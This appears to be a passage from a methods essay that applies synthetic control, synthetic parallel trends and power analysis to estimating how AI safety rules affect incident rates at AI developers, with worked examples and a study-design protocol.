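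In the simulations, λ was set to the exact size of the simulated shift, so these results don't show what happens when a researcher guesses too low. True effects from −0.4 to 0.1 also all had a target of zero, so in that setting the method could never have established that an effect of −0.4 was negative, even with unlimited data.

In the Basque reanalysis, the ordinary synthetic control gave an average effect of about −0.89 thousand dollars per person, while Koo and Guo's estimate at λ = 0 was about −0.74. The estimates differ because Koo and Guo's method includes some slack for sampling error, which allows several similar mixes of regions even at λ = 0. As λ increased, their estimate moved towards zero, reaching it at λ = 0.054. All the confidence intervals they report include zero, even at λ = 0.

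The cross-fitted t-test found a significant loss in the same case, but that result depends on the weights settling on fixed values, which is doubtful because the Spanish regions are similar. Still, I wouldn't conclude from the wider intervals that terrorism may have caused no loss, because Koo and Guo suggest that the short record and the similar donors may have widened them. With 16 donors, each draw contains 169 averages estimated from very few years.

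### Choosing the tolerance for AI developers

λ is in squared units of the incident rate, so few people will have an opinion about it directly. It is easier to start from a change in the business. If the researcher thinks that up to a tenth of the weight could move from chatbot companies to agent companies, she can calculate the λ that admits such a shift. In the example with P and S, it is 0.4. This calculation uses only data from before the rule, so she can publish the answer before seeing any outcomes.

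Noise in the donors' rates sets a lower limit on λ. Koo and Guo assume that the treated developer's remaining shocks are unrelated to the donors' rates, which fails when the weighted average of the donors includes their own shocks. In a factor model with independent shocks, weights that match the treated developer's sensitivities to the factors leave an average product of $-w_j\sigma_j^2$ between the remaining shocks and donor j's rate, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of donor j's shocks. To admit those weights, λ must be at least the largest $w_j\sigma_j^2$. A donor with a weight of one third and 3 incidents a month, at equal usage, would require a λ of about 1.

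This limit can leave the weights almost unrestricted. In the earlier example, donor F should have had all the weight and donor G none, so the tolerance λ must be at least σ². With λ = σ², the weight on F can range from 0.8 to 1 when the shared force has nine times the variance of the shocks, and from 0 to 1 when the two variances are equal.

The donors can also provide a benchmark for how wrong the weights might be. *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error* (Ferguson and Ross, 2020) builds a synthetic control for each donor and measures how far its weights would have to move to predict the donor's later outcome exactly. It then allows the treated unit's weights to be wrong by the same distance. In the tobacco data, the best-fitting weights for Virginia predicted its sales in 2000 rather badly, although other weights fitted the earlier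 years almost as well and predicted 2000 exactly.

Ferguson and Ross also calculate the smallest error in the weights that would make a zero effect plausible. If seven of nine donors had smaller errors than that, the treated developer would have to be harder to predict than those seven for the rule to have had no effect. They warn against reading the share of donors with smaller errors as a p-value, because their analysis leaves out statistical noise.

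A researcher could set λ in the same way, by finding for each donor the smallest tolerance that allows weights on the other donors to predict its later average. With nine donors, at most seven would give a finite tolerance, because no weighted average of the others can match the highest or lowest later average. The comparison also assumes that the treated developer's business changed no more than the donors' did, which is hard to believe of a frontier company that has just released its first agents.

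Whichever tolerance the analyst prefers, she should report results for a range of them, as Koo and Guo do, including the one at which the estimate reaches zero.

### Synthetic parallel trends

Liu (2025), in *Synthetic Parallel Trends*, doesn't use a tolerance. The assumption is that some fixed set of weights, summing to one, reproduces every change in the treated unit's expected outcome without treatment:

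$$\sum_j w_j\left(\mu_{jt}-\mu_{j,t-1}\right)=\mu_{1t}-\mu_{1,t-1}\quad\text{for every } t\text{, before and after treatment,}$$

where $\mu_{jt}$ is unit j's expected outcome without treatment. Because the condition concerns changes, the treated developer may have a permanently higher or lower incident rate than the mix. Difference-in-differences and synthetic control each select one set of weights from those that satisfy the condition before treatment, and assume that it is the right one. Liu keeps them all.

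Suppose three donors' rates rose by 1, 2 and 3 incidents per million hours between two periods before the rule, while the treated developer's rose by 2. Any mix that weights the first and third donors equally matches the treated developer's rise. In the first period after the rule, the donors' rates rise by 1, 4 and 2, and the treated developer's by 1. Putting all the weight on the second donor implies that the treated developer's rate would have risen by 4 without the rule. Splitting the weight equally between the other two implies a rise of 1.5. The effect is therefore between −3 and −0.5 incidents per million hours.

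Finding these two limits is a linear programming problem, in which a computer maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Liu proves that without the requirement that weights can't be negative, the data would either determine the effect exactly or not restrict it at all. In the example, allowing negative weights would make any effect possible.

To allow for sampling error, Liu tests each candidate effect c. The researcher looks for the nonnegative weights that come closest to satisfying all the conditions:

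$$\hat{Q}(c)=\min_w\left[\sum_{t=2}^{T_0}\Big(\sum_jw_j\Delta\hat\mu_{jt}-\Delta\hat\mu_{1t}\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_jw_j\Delta\hat\mu_{jT}-\Delta\hat\mu_{1T}+c\Big)^2\right],$$

where $\Delta\hat\mu$ is an estimated change and T is the first period after treatment. If c is compatible with the assumption, this minimum should be close to zero. The confidence set contains every c for which the minimum is no larger than sampling error could explain. An ordinary bootstrap gives the wrong threshold, so Liu uses a modified one.

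The simulations used the earnings of women in 50 American states from 1979 to 2018. In each of 500 repetitions, one state received an imaginary treatment in 2018 with no effect. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained zero, with their average lengths in brackets.

| Simulated data | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences | Synthetic parallel trends |
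|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends throughout | 94.6% (0.22) | 99.2% (0.26) | 97.6% (0.25) | 100% (0.82) |
| Parallel trends only before treatment | 49.8% (0.22) | 99.8% (1.09) | 100% (1.06) | 100% (1.61) |
| Many sets of weights correct | 95% (0.55) | 95% (0.48) | 95.4% (0.45) | 100% (1.89) |
| Only three relevant donors | 0% (0.55) | 0% (4.64) | 0% (4.96) | 98.4% (6.95) |

In the last row, 46 donors matched the treated state perfectly before treatment and then diverged from it by 5 units. The other methods put most of the weight on these donors, and the resulting intervals never contained the true effect, even when the intervals were nearly 5 units long.

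Liu had to alter the data to run the last two designs, because no state in the original data was a weighted average of the others and the method would have returned an empty set. An empty set at least shows that the assumption is wrong. Studies of frontier developers would often produce one, because nine donors' weights would have to reproduce 33 monthly changes exactly, apart from sampling error. The method looks better suited to a study of hundreds of deployers over a few periods, where many sets of weights could satisfy the conditions.

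Liu's sampling error comes from observing only some of the people in each state, so an AI version would also need something like the random samples of conversations that would suit Canen and Song's method. Because the condition must hold exactly after the rule, a leak that affects only the treated developer would count as part of the rule's effect.

### Which effect each interval covers

Koo and Guo's interval covers the target, which may not be the true effect. In the example with P and S, the target was −0.6 and the true effect could have been −1.4, so an interval from −0.9 to −0.3 could cover the target but miss the true effect. The researcher could conclude that the rule prevented at least 0.3 incidents per million hours, but she couldn't treat 0.9 as an upper limit. Liu's confidence set covers each effect in the range at the stated rate in large samples, so it covers the true effect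 at that rate if the assumption holds.

Liu's assumption is stricter in another respect, since the same weights must be correct before and after the rule. A developer that moved into agents could violate it without warning in the earlier data. Koo and Guo allow for such a move if λ is large enough but, unlike Liu, they don't allow for a permanent difference in level that no mix of donors can match.

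For ten developers with 34 months before the rule and 14 after, Koo and Guo's method is the more practical of the two. It works with monthly rates and doesn't require an exact match. But most of their simulations, including the main one, used independent periods. If shocks last for months, the researcher would have to use a short record to estimate how variable all 64 averages are.

### Are the intervals too wide to use?

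A regulator might reasonably complain that an interval from −3 to −0.5 helps little and that one from −2 to +1 doesn't help at all. When parallel trends held, Liu's intervals were nearly four times as long as those from difference-in-differences, so the extra protection comes with a large loss of precision.

A shorter interval would often be short only because someone had chosen the weights by a rule that the data don't support. The last row of Liu's table is an extreme case. A wide interval can also be enough for a decision. If a safety rule is worthwhile whenever it prevents at least 0.5 incidents per million hours, an interval of −3 to −0.5 is enough to justify it. In the Senate example, according to mlsynth, the perfect fits at least established the sign of the effect.

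I find this reply convincing for ranges that exclude zero, but less so for ranges that include it, where the regulator has to decide on other grounds, such as the cost of the rule or the severity of the harm it addresses. Koo and Guo's target could mislead her, because it is zero both for a range from −2 to +1 and for a range from −0.1 to +0.1. The rule could be preventing 2 incidents per million hours in the first case, but it hardly matters in the second. The researcher should always report the range along with the target.

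Koo and Guo call their target conservative, but it is conservative only for claims about the size of the effect. For a regulator deciding whether to repeal a safety rule, the estimate closest to zero may be the least cautious one in the range.

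## Working through an example and finding what would narrow the interval

Even if a researcher knew the correct weights, and so had no problem with ties or shifting weights, the interval could still be too wide to use because each developer has so few recorded incidents.

### One adopter, eight donors and a year of data

In this hypothetical study, one developer adopts a safety rule and eight donors don't. Without the rule, each of the nine would average 6 incidents per quarter, which is more than most developers would record. Usage is the same for all nine and constant over time, so we can compare counts instead of rates. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, each donor has a weight of one eighth, and there are four quarters of data after adoption.

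With a mean of m incidents per quarter, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau)=\frac{m}{T_1}\Big(1+\sum_j w_j^2\Big)=\frac{6}{4}\Big(1+\frac18\Big)\approx 1.69.$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 1.30 incidents per quarter. A 95% interval extends 2.5 incidents in each direction, or 42% of the baseline of 6. If the researcher has to estimate the variance and uses a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the interval extends 3.6 incidents in each direction, or 60% of the baseline.

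Now suppose the rule cuts incidents by 30%, from 6 to 4.2 a quarter. The developer has about 17 incidents in the year instead of 24, but a Poisson count with a mean of 24 has a standard deviation of 4.9, so a fall of 7 could easily be chance. A 5% test would detect the effect only about 28% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the usual target for power, the researcher would need about 16 quarters of data. The weights would have to stay correct for four years, which is as long as ChatGPT has existed. (A rule that lowers the count also lowers its variance. Allowing for this changes the power to 25% and the requirement to 15 quarters.)

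| Donors sharing the weight equally | Standard error | 95% half-width | Chance of detecting a 30% cut | Quarters needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.50 | 2.9 (49%) | 22% | 22 |
| Eight | 1.30 | 2.5 (42%) | 28% | 16 |
| Unlimited | 1.22 | 2.4 (40%) | 31% | 15 |

With two donors, the interval's half-width based on the t distribution is 4.2 incidents, or 69% of the baseline. With eight donors, the variance is 1.69, of which 1.5 comes from the treated developer's own noise, so even an unlimited number of donors would hardly narrow the interval further.

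Precision depends most on how many incidents the treated developer would have had after adoption without the rule. With eight donors, detecting a 30% cut with 80% power requires about 98 expected incidents, regardless of how many quarters they are spread over. Detecting a 10% cut requires nearly 900.

A study that finds no significant effect should report its minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting. In this example, that is a cut of 3.6 incidents a quarter, or 61%. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) calculates its own minimum detectable effects by running the estimator and test from its main analysis on simulated data. For one treatment, even the largest simulated effect was undetectable, so the paper gives no value.

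### What estimated weights and shared shocks add

In practice the researcher has to estimate the weights. Suppose each weight has a standard error of 0.1 and the donors' expected rates after the rule have a standard deviation of 2 across donors. If the errors in the weights are nearly unrelated, they add 8 × 0.1² × 2² = 0.32 to the variance of the estimated effect, which raises its standard error from 1.30 to 1.42.

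Shared shocks can add more variance. Suppose one moves the treated developer's rate up or down for the whole year, by an amount with a standard deviation of 3 incidents. If the donors are only 70% as sensitive to it, the remaining 30% has a standard deviation of 0.9, which adds 0.81 to the variance. With both additions, the standard error is 1.68, the half-width is 3.3 incidents (55%), and the chance of detecting a 30% cut falls to 19%. Clustering would widen the interval further. If incidents came in bursts that doubled the Poisson variance, even the calculation with known weights would give a half-width of 3.6 incidents.

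Fitting the weights to noisy counts can also hide a real effect. *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method* (2019) explains that when the treated unit has a high baseline, the fit tends to select donors whose earlier outcomes were high by chance. For example, a treated developer with a true average of 8 incidents might be matched to donors that recorded 8 but have a true average of 6. Once the donors return to 6, a rule that lowers the treated developer's rate from 8 to 6 appears to have no effect. In the paper's simulations, synthetic control rejected the null hypothesis too often when there was no effect, but detected larger effects less often than a comparison without matching did.

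### Pooling several adopters

The most effective change to the hypothetical study would be to have more adopters, even at the cost of donors. If A adopters share J equally weighted donors, the variance of their average effect is

$$\frac{m}{T_1}\Big(\frac1A+\frac1J\Big).$$

With four adopters and five donors among the same nine developers, the half-width falls from 2.5 to 1.6 incidents, which is 27% of the baseline. The chance of detecting a 30% cut rises from 28% to 59%. Swapping the numbers of adopters and donors doesn't change the width, so eight adopters with one donor give an interval no narrower than one adopter with eight donors. The effect of a law that covers nearly every frontier developer is therefore hard to estimate precisely, because few donors remain.

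In simulations in *Small Samples and Short Panels*, based on soda consumption among high school students in seven cities, adding treated units reduced the standard error of synthetic difference-in-differences more than adding controls did. With one treated unit and ten controls, the standard error was 0.52 standard deviations of the outcome across units. Raising the number of controls to 40 reduced it to 0.40, while raising the number of treated units to six reduced it to 0.25.

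*Synthetic Controls with Staggered Adoption* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein, 2019) studies how to fit weights for several adopters. Averaging the adopters and fitting one synthetic control to the average is enough when they all adopt at once, as under a law with a fixed start date. This approach can fail when they adopt at different dates, as with the voluntary frameworks, because a mix that matches the average may match none of the adopters, and the factors that affect the outcome may differ from one adoption date to the next.

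Fitting each adopter separately has the opposite weakness, because small misses in the same direction add up. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted combination of the two kinds of miss. They tested this on laws, passed by 33 American states between 1964 and 1987, that required school districts to bargain with teachers' unions. Weighting the two kinds equally cut the miss for the average state by 80% compared with separate fits. They found no effect on teachers' salaries or school spending.

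Pooling estimates an average across adopters, so a rule that works at one company and fails at another may seem to have a moderate effect at both. Pooling also doesn't average out shocks that hit all the adopters at once. *Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Multiple Treated Units* (2019) found that with more than one treated unit, the placebo test may have less power than Andrews's end-of-sample test when there are many periods relative to units.

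### Matching on several types of incident

A researcher could also fit one set of weights to several types of incident, such as leaked chats, harmful medical advice and agents that exceed their permissions. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Improve the Synthetic Control Method* (Sun, Ben-Michael and Feller, 2023) shows that this can help when K outcomes depend on the same forces but have independent noise. Their average then contains less noise, so the fit is more likely to match those forces. The paper's upper bounds on the bias from imperfect fit and from overfitting both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

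In the earlier example with donors F and G, averaging four types of incident that have the same sensitivities would raise F's weight from 2/3 to 0.83 and cut the false effect from 1 to 0.5.

But matching on several incident types doesn't reduce the noise after adoption. The weights in the hypothetical study are already correct, so matching on four types would leave the half-width for any one of them at 2.5 incidents. Adding the types together would reduce the relative noise, but the estimate would then be the effect on total incidents, most of which might be of the least serious type.

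Sun and colleagues apply the method to Flint, Michigan, where a change of water supply in 2014 exposed about 100,000 residents to contaminated water. The original study compared Flint's schools with those in 54 other districts on four outcomes. Using separate weights for each outcome matched all four almost perfectly over the eight years before the change, which suggests overfitting, and each set of weights relied on largely different districts. Using common weights for all four outcomes gave a less close fit. The estimated effects with common weights were a fall in maths scores, little change in reading or attendance, and a rise in the share of pupils with special needs.

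The researcher has to check that the same forces drive all the outcomes. Sun and colleagues suggest leaving out each outcome in turn and seeing whether weights fitted to the others still track it. In Flint this worked for reading and maths but less well for attendance. For AI, chat leaks may depend on ordinary software faults while harmful advice depends on how developers train their models, so one set of weights could fit neither. The noise in each outcome must also be separate. If one hack counts both as a data leak and as an escaped agent, averaging the two series reduces the noise less.

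Extra outcomes help most when the record before treatment is short. *Synthetic Controls with Multiple Outcomes* (2023) presents a method that needs only a few pre-treatment periods if there are several related outcomes. A developer whose products are two years old might therefore still be usable if it kept separate records of each type of incident.

### Monthly data, near misses and audits

Splitting the same incidents into months doesn't make the interval narrower. In the hypothetical study, each developer would average 2 incidents a month for 12 months, and the half-width would still be 42% of the baseline.

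Monthly data can give the weights more real variation to match, but also more noise. Sun, Ben-Michael and Feller (2024), in *Temporal Aggregation for the Synthetic Control Method*, show that averaging short periods into longer ones reduces the noise that biases the fit. But if the shared forces mainly vary within those longer periods, averaging removes the movements that the weights need to match. A three-year record of AI incidents would shrink to three annual points, too few to separate a jailbreak in spring from a model release in autumn. They suggest giving the monthly and yearly fits equal importance and then varying the balance. In their reanalysis of births in Texas after the state restricted abortion in 2021, this gave a slightly larger effect than the monthly fit alone.

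Developers may also publish figures at different frequencies, such as monthly and quarterly. In simulations in *Synthetic Control Method with Mixed Frequency Data*, using only the donors that reported at the treated unit's frequency gave much worse results than combining all the donors. A researcher should therefore try combining the two groups before discarding either.

To narrow the interval, the researcher needs to count events that happen more often. Near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't, might be ten times as common as incidents. With 60 a quarter instead of 6, the interval's half-width would fall to 13% of the baseline, and the study would almost certainly detect a 30% cut.

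A 30% cut in near misses may not reduce serious harm, though. Suppose that only 6 of the 60 near misses could have led to serious harm. A rule could prevent 18 of the other 54 and leave those 6 unchanged. To check whether near misses predict harm, the researcher would need a long record of harmful incidents, which is missing. The number of near misses recorded also depends heavily on how hard a developer looks for them, so a reporting rule could easily raise the count.

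Standardised audits avoid that detection problem. An auditor could give every developer's model the same 1,000 tasks each quarter and count failures the same way. If old models are still available, the auditor could test those too and collect data from before the rule. But a developer can train its models to pass the audit without making them safer for customers, and a rule that requires the audit gives developers a reason to do this. The researcher should therefore call the result an effect on audit failures, and also report the effect on harmful incidents, even though the interval for that effect will be wide.

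### Comparing products instead of companies

Dividing developers into products increases the number of units but not the number of incidents. If the treated developer's 6 incidents come from three products with 2 each, their total has the same variance as before. Comparing products can still be better than comparing developers, because a coding agent at one company probably has more in common with another company's coding agent than with its own company's medical chatbot.

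The products of one company also share staff, models and security systems, so their shocks are correlated. Ten products whose shocks have a correlation of 0.3 provide only as much information as 2.7 unrelated ones. A researcher who treats them as independent will report an interval too narrow by a factor of nearly two. A placebo test that permutes products has the same problem if the company adopted the rule for all of them at once.

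### Rolling the rule out in phases

If a developer or regulator can choose who adopts a rule first, it can design the comparison in advance. *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*, by Abadie and Zhao, does this with the example of a ride-sharing company that wants to test a new pay plan for drivers in a few cities. Choosing one city at random would be fair on average, but the company runs the test only once, and the chosen city may be unlike all the others.

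They instead use past data to choose both the treated and the untreated cities, so that each group's weighted average resembles the whole market. Their test requires the researcher to leave some periods before treatment "blank", which means not using them to fit the weights. With five blank periods and five treated ones, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten. The p-value is the share of these choices with an average absolute gap at least as large as the one during treatment, so it can be as low as 1/252, or about 0.004. The test is exact if the shared forces behave alike in the blank and treated periods.

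Abadie and Zhao simulated 15 units over 30 periods:

| Maximum number of treated units | Average absolute error | Share of simulations that detected the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.93 | 64% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 89% |
| 7 | 0.94 | 93% |

The true effects were large, averaging 2 to 13 times the standard deviation of the noise, so detection rates would be much lower for a safety rule with a modest effect. The gain from treating a few more units is still large.

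An AI developer could introduce a safeguard, such as a new filter or limits on agents' internet access, in some countries first, or assign it to a random half of its users. Randomising users removes doubt about whether the two groups are comparable, but incidents would still be scarce. Each half of the hypothetical developer's users would have only about 12 incidents a year, so the interval's half-width would be 80% of the baseline. Counting near misses instead, at 60 a quarter, would reduce it to 25%. Abusive users could also open new accounts to escape the safeguard, which would make it look more effective than it is.

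A regulator could randomise start dates across companies. Illinois already delays its audit duty by a year for every large developer. Suppose a similar law covered nine developers and the regulator chose four at random to start a year before the other five. There are 126 possible groups of four, so a permutation test could produce a p-value as low as 0.008, whereas a placebo test with one adopter among nine can't go below 0.11. The researcher would also not have to account for why some companies adopted early. However, the companies chosen to start early would probably object, and safeguards could still spread to the others during the year.

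### Choosing the result after seeing the data

A researcher can also make an interval look narrower, or an effect look significant, by trying several versions of the analysis. In *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018) simulated 20 units with no treatment effect and fitted synthetic controls in seven common ways, which differed only in the past outcomes they matched. With 12 periods before treatment, at least one of the seven gave a significant result at the 5% level in 14% of the simulations. With 400 periods, the figure was still about 13% to 15%.

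Two of the seven methods caused many of the false positives. One matched only the average of the past outcomes, and the other matched only the first, middle and last. In the simulations, one donor should have received all the weight. With 12 periods, matching on the average put more than 80% of the weight on the wrong donors, compared with 23% to 32% for methods that used many past outcomes. Dropping the two methods greatly reduced false positives in long records but didn't eliminate them in short ones. Requiring a good fit before treatment didn't reliably prevent them either.

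Ferman and colleagues also reanalysed a study of how oil and gas discoveries affected national income, trying 14 versions for each country. The effect was significant in all 14 for Equatorial Guinea but in only two for Ecuador. All 14 fitted well for Ecuador, so a researcher who wanted a significant result could have reported one of those two. They recommend publishing several versions and averaging the test statistics into a single test. The averaged test gave a p-value of 0.03 for Equatorial Guinea and 0.31 for Ecuador. For California's tobacco law, it raised the p-value from the original 0.026 to 0.077.

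A study of an AI safety rule involves many more choices than these seven. The researcher can date SB 53 from when it was introduced, signed or took effect, take incidents from different databases, and measure usage in hours or tokens. The chance of finding at least one significant result is therefore probably higher than 14%.

### A protocol for producing or judging a study

1. Fix the donors, the adoption date, the definition of an incident, the penalty on the weights and the method of inference before looking at outcomes after the rule. Match on many past outcomes, not just their average. If the data are already public, report every reasonable version and a combined test.

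2. Simulate panels with the same dimensions as the real one, such as nine developers with 12 quarters before the rule and four after. Start with no effect and count how often the test rejects. *Small Samples and Short Panels* offers a template. Its simulations take shared forces and noise from real data, make units with higher outcomes more likely to be treated, and create 1,900 datasets for each design. With one treated unit, ten controls, 15 periods before treatment and five after, 95% intervals from synthetic difference-in-differences covered the true effect only 90% of the time. The exercise also exposed a fault in a widely available software package, which was reporting standard errors that were far too small.

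3. Add effects of different sizes to the simulated data and report the smallest one that the study would detect 80% of the time. If no plausible rule could have an effect that large, wait for more data or look for more adopters before running the study.

4. Repeat the analysis with false adoption dates before the real one, and without each donor in turn. Report all the results, and name every developer left out of the donor pool with the reason for leaving it out. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a checklist for judging published studies, asks about the fit before treatment, any trimming of the donor pool, and whether the result survives other estimators.

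5. State what the interval covers. In the hypothetical study with known weights, the 95% interval for the average effect over the year extends 2.5 incidents in each direction. An interval for a single quarter extends 5.1. If several sets of weights are plausible and they move the estimate by up to 1 incident either way, an interval that allows for all of them extends 3.5.
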